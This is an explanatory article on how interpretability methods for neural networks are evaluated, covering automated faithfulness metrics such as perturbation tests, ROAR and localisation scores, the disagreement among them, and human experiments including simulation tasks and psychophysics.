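# Evaluating interpretability with and without people: automated metrics, human experiments, and the case for testing explanations in use

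## What does it mean to evaluate an explanation, and why are there two ways of doing it?

Deep neural networks and many other machine-learning models compute their outputs from very large sets of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a given photograph or sentence led to a given answer. Researchers in interpretability, also known as explainable AI or XAI, try to explain such answers with, for example, a heatmap over an image, a list of influential words, or a changed input that would have produced a different answer. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Although this definition includes a person, researchers often evaluate explanations without one, by computing a score from the model and the explanation. Others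 show explanations to people and measure what those people then do. The two methods can give different answers about which explanation is better.

Suppose a neural network labels a photograph of a face "happy". A second program scores each pixel by its importance to that label and overlays the scores on the photograph as a heatmap, with the corners of the mouth bright and the background dark. Is this heatmap a good explanation? Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, built an experiment on nearly this case, using photographs of happy and angry faces and an open-source emotion classifier.

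The question could be about faithfulness, plausibility or usefulness. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the model's output, which here means whether the output really depended on the mouth. The heatmap may also seem sensible because people smile with their mouths. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to humans, and insist on keeping it separate from faithfulness. Usefulness depends on the task. The heatmap may help a person label faces faster, catch the network's mistakes, or predict its output on the next photograph, and it may help with one of these but not another.

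An explanation can be faithful to the model and still look wrong. Biessmann and Refiano mention models that learn to recognise a basketball by the court around it. A faithful heatmap for such a model highlights the floor, and a viewer who expects the ball will call it a bad heatmap, although it has exposed the fault an engineer would want to find. An odd explanation can come from an error in the model or in the explanation method, and inspection cannot show which. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) take this point from earlier work in their review of the field, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*.

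An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more worrying. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a program that learns from human-written explanations to produce a fluent paragraph after each of a model's decisions. The paragraphs will sound right but may have nothing to do with how the model decided. Heatmaps carry the same risk. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding that some closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in any picture without access to the classifier. People can easily mistake a neatly outlined face for the reason behind a classification. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all when a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also concludes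 that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, though this is less obvious. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and reject the others, so they would make better decisions even though every highlight misdescribed the model. Conversely, a faithful explanation may not help anyone. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to give insight. A heatmap that marked the whole face would be an example.

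### How three attribution methods score a pixel

Different procedures produce different heatmaps for the same network and the same face. Biessmann and Refiano compared three such procedures, called attribution methods, which score each input feature (here each pixel) by its importance to a prediction. All three work backwards through the network from the output to the pixels, but each passes back a different quantity.

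For example, a toy network might take two pixels as input, *p* with brightness 3 and *q* with brightness 1. Hidden unit *A* adds the two pixels and hidden unit *B* copies *p*. Each unit outputs its value if that value is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit) that is common in image networks. The score for "happy" is *A* minus half of *B*, so 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

The plain gradient is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x, which measures how fast the score f changes when one pixel x changes by a tiny amount and the other pixels stay fixed. Brightening *p* raises *A*, which adds to the score, but also raises *B*, which cancels half of that gain, so the gradient for *p* is 0.5. Brightening *q* raises only *A*, so its gradient is 1, and *q* matters more than *p* by this method.

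Guided backpropagation adds one step to the ordinary gradient computation. An ordinary gradient stops at any ReLU that output zero in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also sets to zero any negative value that reaches a ReLU in the backward pass, so only paths with a positive influence on the score remain. In the toy network, the value reaching *B* is −0.5, so the method sets it to zero, and *p* and *q* each get a value of 1.

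Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself rather than measuring the effect of small changes. It works backward from the score, sharing each unit's relevance among its inputs, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the pixels. Under the simplest rule, each input's share is proportional to what it contributed. Of the 2.5, *A* receives 4 and *B* receives −1.5. *A*'s 4 divides into 3 for *p* and 1 for *q*, and all of *B*'s −1.5 goes to *p*. That leaves *p* with 1.5 and *q* with 1, which add up to the original score, so *p* now matters more than *q*. Practical versions of LRP use more elaborate sharing rules and don't always preserve the total exactly.

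So one method ranks *q* higher, another ranks *p* higher and the third ranks them equally, and all three calculations are correct. Sensitivity to a small change and share of the total are different quantities, but both are called "importance", so arithmetic alone can't settle which heatmap to show someone.

### The three levels of Doshi-Velez and Kim

Researchers usually classify evaluations of explanations with the taxonomy that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, which sorts them by whether people take part and how realistic their task is. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still uses the taxonomy's terms.

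In an application-grounded evaluation, a system's intended users do the task it was built for. If a model is meant to support diagnosis, doctors diagnose patients with its help, and the experimenter checks whether they do better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also compare this improvement with a demanding baseline, the improvement doctors would get from explanations produced by other humans. According to Marcinkevičs and Vogt's *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), such studies, done properly, arguably give the strongest evidence of success. They also take the most expert time and the most careful experimental design, and their results are specific to one application. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that they are rare in research on language models for these reasons. Recruitment is easier if the experts do only a shortened or partial version of the task.

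A human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, ideally without losing its essence. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk used explanations to judge which of two text classifiers was better. Doshi-Velez and Kim list other designs, in which participants pick the better of two explanations, say what would have to change in the input for the model to give another answer, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. The last is a simulation task. If the network labels a face "angry", a participant who predicts "angry" is right, even if the face isn't angry. Laypeople are cheaper than doctors and there are many more of them, but the simplified task may not resemble the real one in the respects that matter.

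A functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. Instead, it measures a formal proxy for the quality of the explanation. In another of Marcinkevičs and Vogt's examples, Shrikumar and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, masked the features that an attribution method had marked as important, and recorded how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Such a test requires only computation, so researchers don't have to recruit participants or apply to an ethics board, but they do have to justify the proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once the class of model or the measure had been validated, for instance by experiments with people. They said it might also suit immature methods and cases in which a human experiment would be unethical.

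Their account of why people need explanations helps explain the strictness. Some systems, such as those that sort letters by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because the problem is well studied and the solution has proved itself in real use. People need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system, as when a lender wants a loan model to be fair but cannot reduce fairness to a formula. An explanation lets them look for what the formula left out. A proxy for the quality of explanations is also a formula, so it may leave things out too.

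### What each kind of evaluation is for

People may not be the right judges of every property of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Asking people whether a heatmap is right measures its plausibility instead. If they are right, the usual kind of human study is the wrong way to test faithfulness, and computation is preferable for more than its lower cost.

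There are also practical reasons to evaluate explanations without people. Nauta and colleagues report from the literature that small changes in settings can turn one attribution method into thousands of variants, far more than any experiment could test with people. Developers also need something tractable to optimise, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that proxy metrics provide it. They complain, however, that the link between these technical objectives and the uses people have for explanations is mostly missing.

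The distinction between automated metrics and experiments only roughly matches the one between faithfulness and usefulness, because "automated" describes how a score is produced rather than what it measures. For example, a researcher can compare a heatmap with a region that somebody outlined in advance. This requires no new participants, but it tests agreement with human expectations. Nauta and colleagues found that agreement with prior knowledge was among the properties that papers quantified most often.

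Biessmann and Refiano call the two kinds of measure NHIL ("no humans in the loop") and HIL ("humans in the loop"). They say automated evaluation is scalable and reproducible, and suffers less from algorithmic bias, by which they mean a person's excessive trust in a model's prediction. Participants who copy the model's errors carry them into the results, a problem that scoring masked images with a program avoids. But they consider these metrics of limited use as long as nobody understands how they relate to measures that take human cognition into account. In the later workshop version, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), they found that their automated scores did not reproduce the ranking that came from people, and they again recommended studying interpretability "in its natural habitat, human-ML interaction".

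They openly assume that the definition of interpretability is inherently tied to a human observer. This is hard to deny for usefulness, but Jacovi and Goldberg would deny it for faithfulness. The complaint about automated metrics also would not apply to a metric with a known and stable relation to human performance.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few published methods offer evidence of such a relation, if only because few include any human data. The counts vary widely, mostly because they cover different things.

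Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% of the papers and user studies in 22%, and a paper could have both. Of the papers with a user study, 23% (about 16 papers) included domain experts as participants. Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over the period, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around a fifth.

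Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure, 0.7%, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainability in the Scopus database and narrowed them to 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They removed 16 as off topic and read the other 237. Of these, 128 reported a study with people, which is 54% of the papers they read and 0.7% of the original 18,254.

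The 0.7% is better treated as a lower bound than as an estimate. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so a human study was missed if the abstract did not mention it in the right words. The search string that Suh and colleagues print does not contain the word "study", so an abstract that mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases would have been missed. They reply that a tenfold error would still leave the figure at 7%, which is fair. But the 128 papers they read give little reassurance about quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many of the studies asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

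The most recent count lies between the other two. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 11% of the papers as including user studies and 56% as claiming to test faithfulness. A hand check covered only 25 answers and found 88% agreement, and the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The difference between 22% and 11% does not show that user studies have declined, because the conferences differ, Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, and the newer set has a large share of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, some of which does not claim to help users.

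Practitioners seem to be in much the same position. Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Four had run a user study, and fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

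## How do automated metrics score an explanation, and how far can they be trusted?

In the most popular automated tests of a heatmap, researchers damage the image where the heatmap is brightest and check whether the model's output changes. If a network classified a face as "happy" because of the mouth, covering the mouth should lower its score for "happy" more than covering the wall behind the head. Researchers use these tests, called perturbation tests, to measure faithfulness. They don't need to know in advance where the evidence lies, because they measure the change in the model's own score.

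### The perturbation test, step by step

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended an earlier test on black-and-white images to colour photographs. The test uses only the order in which a heatmap ranks the parts of an image. The experimenter replaces the top-ranked part with random colours, runs the classifier on the altered image and records the score for the class it originally predicted. The experimenter then replaces the next part as well and runs the classifier again. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image. The scores form a curve that falls faster the better the heatmap has identified what the model relied on.

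To turn the curve into a number, they average the gap between the original score and the score at each step. If *f* is the classifier's score, *x*⁽⁰⁾ the intact image, *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after *k* replacements and *L* the total number of replacements, the value for one image is

(1 / (*L* + 1)) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ *f*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

The mean of this value over all test images is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and larger is better. Many later papers instead report the area under the curve, called the deletion score, for which smaller is better.

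Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three collections, and LRP had the largest AOPC on all three. Heatmaps made from the size of the gradient did worst overall, and on one collection they did worse than destroying squares in random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the gradient measuring sensitivity to a small change rather than evidence for a class.

The insertion version of the test works in reverse. The experimenter starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a good heatmap makes the score rise quickly. In a simpler version, the experimenter reveals only the top-ranked pixels, such as the top tenth, and runs the model once.

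Hiding a heatmap's top-ranked region and revealing only that region can favour different heatmaps, because an image often contains the same evidence in two places. In an invented example, a network scores an intact face 0.9 for "happy", the mouth alone 0.5 and the cheeks alone 0.1. Hiding the mouth lowers the score only to 0.8, because the creases around the eyes carry much the same information. Hiding the cheeks lowers it to 0.6, because no other region replaces the information they carry. A test that reveals the top region therefore favours a heatmap that ranks the mouth first, while a test that hides it favours one that ranks the cheeks first.

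Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this conflict is general. They take two measures from research on text classifiers. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the selected words remain, so smaller is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are deleted, so larger is better. These measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Either can also conflict with infidelity, which measures how poorly the attribution scores predict the change in output when the input is changed at random. If φ is the list of attribution scores, *I* the random change and *s* the model's score, infidelity is the average of (φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])², and lower is better.

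### What to put in place of a hidden pixel

A network for photographs needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a pixel means giving it some other value. The experimenter chooses that value, and the choice can determine the result. In the following invented example, methods A and B each rank the pixels of one photograph, and the experimenter hides them in four equal steps, once with grey and once with blur.

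| Method and fill | None hidden | 25% | 50% | 75% | All hidden | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, grey | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| B, grey | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| A, blur | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| B, blur | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

Each area is the sum of half the first score, half the last score and all the scores between them, multiplied by the step width of 0.25. For A with grey, that is (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) × 0.25 = 0.325. A smaller area is better, so A scores better with grey and B scores better with blur, even though the photograph, network and heatmaps are the same in both cases.

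Such reversals can occur even in a simple network. In the two-pixel network described earlier, *p* had brightness 3 and *q* had brightness 1. LRP ranked *p* first, and the plain gradient ranked *q* first. Setting *p* to zero lowers the score from 2.5 to 1, while setting *q* to zero lowers it only to 1.5, so LRP has the better ranking under this fill. But if the experimenter adds the same small amount of noise to either pixel, the score changes twice as much for *q* as for *p*, so the gradient has the better ranking.

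Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for linear models in general. With zero as the fill, methods such as gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, get the best possible deletion score. In the two-pixel network, gradient times input gives the same scores as LRP. With added uniform noise, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it are optimal. A researcher who picks a fill therefore favours some of the methods being compared, probably without meaning to.

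Picard and colleagues also tested a standard image network, ResNet-50, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They tried 11 fills, including noise, single colours and local shuffling of pixels. The ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the fill, and this was also true for a second type of network. An earlier metric, SRG, was designed to make the rankings consistent across fills, but they found that it did not entirely do so once they added more methods and fills.

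The choice of fill for removed pixels matters more when developers optimise for the test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method on a deletion and insertion objective, and the method does particularly well on deletion. It also reports results on other metrics to show that the gains are not an artefact of the training objective. This is the right check, but several of those metrics also work by removing pixels.

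### Damaged images and the retraining remedy

A photograph covered in grey squares is unlike anything in the network's training data, so its score may fall either because the evidence is gone or because networks behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. This is called the off-distribution problem. The blank patches may also affect the prediction themselves. When Picard and colleagues replaced entire images with fill, the networks still confidently predicted some class for most of the fills.

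The same problem undermines insertion, even though Picard and colleagues found its rankings much more stable than deletion's. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. The researchers think insertion mainly gives the best scores to whichever method brings the image close to that distribution in the fewest steps. If so, its rankings are stable for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness.

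Filling the removed part of an image with something realistic, such as a background painted by a generative model, can make a correct heatmap score badly. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heatmap marks the snow, but the generative model replaces it with more snow, so the classifier's score does not fall and the heatmap is rated poorly. They instead compute a fill for each network, an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This fill removes more information than existing fills while staying closer to the training data, but these improvements alone do not show that it ranks explanation methods correctly.

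*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), a test that retrains the network on the damaged images. ROAR computes a heatmap for every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, removing between 10% and 90% of each image's pixels. A new network with the same architecture learns from scratch on these images, so the grey patches are no longer unfamiliar. The better the heatmaps, the more the new network's accuracy should fall.

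A control experiment by Hooker and colleagues strongly supports retraining. The intact network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but retraining on images damaged in the same way raised it to 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still held most of the information the task needs, and most of the drop in accuracy came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images.

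They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

Under ROAR, three common heatmap methods (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) did no better than a random ranking or an edge detector, and often did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute heatmaps for several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared heatmaps, while VarGrad takes the variance of the heatmaps.

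However, ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps. Suppose the original network relied on mouths and the heatmaps correctly marked them. With the mouth missing from every training photograph, the new network could learn to use the eyes, and accuracy would hardly fall. The correct heatmaps would then get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant features. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered, but that a result with no fall is ambiguous. By that argument, ROAR gives stronger evidence that VarGrad works than that plain gradients fail. Comparing the result with random removal only partly solves this problem, because random removal damages every region equally, while removing the pixels a heatmap ranks highest may delete one copy of the evidence and leave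 another intact.

Even VarGrad's success is open to question. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD, a related test that avoids retraining, are persistently biased towards blurry heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image, so this bias could explain part of the gap. Klein, Lüth and colleagues used other metrics in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) and found no substantial gain in faithfulness from VarGrad or ordinary SmoothGrad. This agrees with the ROAR results for ordinary SmoothGrad but contradicts them for VarGrad.

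ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues prepared 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. And because ROAR only scores a method overall, a doctor cannot use it to check whether the heatmap on the screen is a good one.

### Scoring a heatmap against what people marked

Localisation metrics avoid damaging the image by comparing the heatmap with a region someone has already outlined. The pointing game takes the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if it lies inside a box around the object. *xAI-CV* (2025) lists this check among the standard measures for saliency maps. Intersection over union uses more of the heatmap. The experimenter keeps the pixels above some threshold and divides the area they share with the outlined object by the area the two cover together. If the heatmap keeps 40 pixels, the object covers 60 and they share 30, the result is 30/70,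 or about 0.43. The score can change with the threshold as well as the heatmap.

Other benchmarks reuse records of where people looked or what they marked. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark for images and text by pooling several annotators' markings. *There is More to Attention* (2025) compares saliency maps with records of human gaze and with SALICON, a collection of 20,000 images over which people moved a mouse to show where they were attending.

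All these scores assume that the model relies on the same parts of an image that people do. The basketball classifier relies on the court, so an accurate heatmap would miss the ball and score poorly on the pointing game. A method that always outlined the ball would score well even though it misdescribed the model. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) warns of such cases.

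Localisation scores assume that the model's evidence lies inside the outlined object, but this can be false even when the model works as intended. Samek and colleagues use the example of a handwritten 3. The empty space on its left, where an 8 would have strokes, helps distinguish it from an 8. A heatmap that covers only the ink of the 3 would match the outline but leave out evidence that the classifier needs. *There is More to Attention* treats agreement with gaze as a measure of plausibility and uses perturbation tests for correctness. Localisation scores are also better treated as measures of plausibility, unless there is independent evidence that the model used the outlined object.

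Researchers can test a heatmap by planting the evidence a network must use. In *M4*, a benchmark from 2023, Li, Du and colleagues painted patches onto photographs and reversed the labels of the patched ones, so that a network could answer correctly only by using the patch. A heatmap for a network that has learned this task should mark the patch. On ResNet-50, the three attribution methods they compared scored between 0.998 and 1.000 out of 1, against about 0.08 for a random heatmap. The test could therefore distinguish these methods from a random heatmap, but hardly from one another. It also required a network that had learned an artificial task, and a method that finds a painted patch may still do badly on subtler evidence. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends this approach to tables and time series, where reliable known answers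 have been scarcer.

### Do automated metrics agree with each other?

Metrics that measure faithfulness well should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using statistics that psychologists use to evaluate psychological tests. Because the true importance of each pixel is unknown, they could not establish whether a metric measures what it should (validity), but they could test whether it gives consistent results (reliability). A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough, because a metric can consistently measure the wrong thing.

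Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and, for comparison, an edge detector, using one small network and 10,000 test images. When they hid the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input scored best if the hidden pixels were filled with the average colour, and a method called SHAP scored best if they were filled with random colours. When they hid the least relevant pixels first, so that a slower fall in the network's performance was better, the ranking reversed. The edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. The edge detector's success shows that the metric can reward a heatmap that contains no information about the model. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this is partly because the edge detector and deep Taylor maps give low relevance to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average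 colour removes little that the network needs.

The rankings also varied from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a metric ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, but that calculation included the edge detector, which ranked consistently low on that metric. Among the four real methods alone, the highest was 0.37. Averages over 10,000 images had very narrow margins of error, so a table of averages would have looked precise but been little help in predicting how the methods would rank on the next image.

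Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and dataset, so they present their study as an illustration that metrics can fail in this way. Larger benchmarks have since found the problem elsewhere. For example, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) covered eight attribution methods, six network architectures and four datasets, and found that rankings can diverge when the evaluation settings change.

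M4 compares five metrics, and no explanation method did best overall in its results for ResNet-50. Integrated gradients scored best when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and SmoothGrad had the lowest infidelity. GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, scored best on the gap between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves. It also agreed most with a consensus heatmap averaged over several networks. This consensus score has a weakness similar to that of localisation. It assumes that well-trained networks rely on the same evidence, so an accurate heatmap of a network that relies on unusual evidence would score badly.

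Li and colleagues found some agreement between metrics across networks and methods. The gap between the two curves correlated with the consensus score at 0.58. The consensus score correlated with infidelity at −0.59, which also indicates agreement because lower infidelity is better. But the most-relevant-first score had almost no correlation with either, and it barely distinguished real heatmaps from random ones. A random heatmap scored 0.599 and GradCAM 0.628, compared with 0.008 and 0.424 on the gap between the curves. Hiding the top pixels damages the image whichever pixels they are, and subtracting one curve from the other seems to remove much of that effect.

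The benchmark by Klein and colleagues is larger, with 17 attribution methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset, including three-dimensional data. They grouped the metrics by purpose and tested whether those in a group agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. The metrics usually did for three methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including gradient times input. Disagreement varied greatly between explanation methods but was similar across networks and datasets, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by choosing a standard dataset.

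Close agreement between metrics can also mislead, because the metrics may share a flaw. This seems to have happened with the three complexity metrics that Klein and colleagues included, which are supposed to reward concise heatmaps. The three agreed almost perfectly, yet they rated GradCAM and similar methods as especially complex, although those methods' heatmaps look compact. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so they count a thin scatter of dots as simpler than one solid patch.

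The most recent comparison is somewhat more encouraging. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric that builds a predictor from an explanation and tests it on new data. Within a given dataset and model, the metric's rankings correlated at about 0.45 with those of faithfulness correlation, a perturbation metric that hides random subsets of features, and at about 0.43 with those of infidelity. These correlations suggest that the metrics have something in common, but they are far too low for one to replace another.

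Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting both their average and how much the metrics disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives similar advice and says that no single metric should be treated as authoritative. Using many metrics guards against researchers picking one because it favours their own method. But an average rank depends on which metrics they include, and it is harder to interpret if the metrics measure different things.

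Shanklin and colleagues think that some of the disagreement reflects an incomplete definition. Requiring an explanation to accurately represent the model's behaviour leaves open which changes to the input matter, what counts as a good response and how to combine the results. They argue that the intended use can settle some of these choices. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, listing the principal reasons for the decision. The form of the notice and the law behind it justify parts of a test but still leave some choices open. A heatmap on a photograph usually comes with much less guidance, and it is hard to think of a use that would favour grey squares over blurred ones.

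Biessmann and Refiano count reproducibility among the advantages of automated evaluation. Anyone who runs the same code with the same settings should get the same ranking, apart from small differences where the test uses random numbers. But the ranking may change with a different fill for the removed pixels, a reversal of the order in which pixels are removed, or a different metric with the same stated purpose. Repeating the test with identical settings doesn't show whether the ranking is stable under these changes.

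## How do experiments with people score an explanation, and what do they cost?

An experimenter can compare two heatmaps for the happy-face classifier by asking people which one they find more convincing, or by measuring how well they do a task with each. The choice of task matters as much as the choice of fill does in a perturbation test, because a heatmap may help with one task and not another.

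### What participants do

Ratings are the simplest measure to collect. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed students explanations of a model's predictions and asked them to answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such ratings measure plausibility.

A simulation task tests how well people can predict a model's output, whether or not that output is correct. DARPA, the American defence research agency, defined simulatability as this ability, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). Hase and Bansal used two versions of the task. In forward simulation, participants predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of that input. For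 example, a model labelled the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text, marked "funny" and "moment" as positive words. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept those two words, so a participant who relied on LIME would expect the label to stay positive, which it did.

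An accurate model can make simulation too easy. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, someone who ignores the heatmap and labels every face correctly will predict 95% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, and told participants this, so always giving the true label would score only 50%.

In assisted annotation, participants see a text or image with an explanation and give the label they think is correct. The experimenter checks their answers against the true labels and records how long they take. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, preferred this to simulation, partly because their models were right so often that the two tasks were almost the same. They also argued that people usually want explanations to help them reach the right answer, and that experimenters can detect an explanation that leads people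 to repeat the model's mistakes only by comparing answers with the truth.

Team accuracy is the share of correct final decisions when people also see the model's prediction. The experimenter needs a group that sees the prediction without an explanation, because the prediction alone may account for the whole improvement. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that predictions made people more accurate and that explanations had no significant further effect. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people were right 63% of the time on their own and the AI 75% of the time, and explanations again brought no significant gain. An earlier study by Lai and Tan found that explanations improved joint decisions. But their AI was far more accurate than their participants, so anything that persuaded people to follow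 the AI more often would have raised team accuracy, whether or not they understood it.

Researchers still rarely measure decisions directly. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues describe ratings and simulation tasks as the common substitutes.

### What psychophysics adds

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates the measurable strength of a stimulus to what people perceive. An experimenter might play a tone at many levels of loudness and plot how often listeners detect it at each one, which gives a curve. *PsyPhy* (2016) adapts these procedures to computer vision models. It describes the human version as recording average accuracy, and if possible response time, at each stimulus level.

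A hypothetical experiment illustrates why this matters for explanations. Participants look at photographs that blend a neutral face with a happy or an angry one, and must say which emotion they see.

| Strength of expression | Correct without heatmap | Correct with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 40% | 75% | 88% |
| 60% | 90% | 94% |
| 100% | 99% | 99% |

The heatmap helps a great deal on faint expressions. It would have seemed useless if the experimenter had used only full-strength expressions, because people can recognize an obvious smile without help. The curve also lets us summarize the benefit as the expression strength participants need to reach 75% correct, which is 40% without the heatmap and 20% with it.

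Psychophysicists often use a forced choice, in which participants must pick one of two answers even if they are unsure, so guessing scores 50% on average. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) applied this method to single units inside an image network. Participants saw reference images for a unit, such as synthetic pictures meant to show what activates it, and then two copies of a photograph with different regions covered. They chose the copy they thought would change the unit's activity less. The study ran more than 12,000 trials with 323 crowd workers and recorded their confidence and reaction times as well as their choices.

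A related experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) also included practice trials and catch trials, and it repeated some trials at the end to measure directly how reliably each participant gave the same answers. Biessmann and Refiano drew on the same tradition for their experiment with faces.

### Combining accuracy and speed

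People who hurry make more mistakes, so an explanation may make one group faster and another more accurate. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combine the two in a single number, the information transfer rate (ITR). If *H* stands for the human answers, *M* for the model's predictions and *t* for the average response time in seconds, the rate is

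ITR = *I*(*H*; *M*) / *t*

where *I* is the mutual information,

*I*(*H*; *M*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *m*) log₂ [ *p*(*h*, *m*) / ( *p*(*h*) *p*(*m*) ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of a human answer *h* and a model prediction *m*. Mutual information measures how much knowing the person's answer reduces uncertainty about the model's prediction. With two equally common classes, it is 1 bit if the answers always match the predictions and 0 if the answers and predictions are unrelated.

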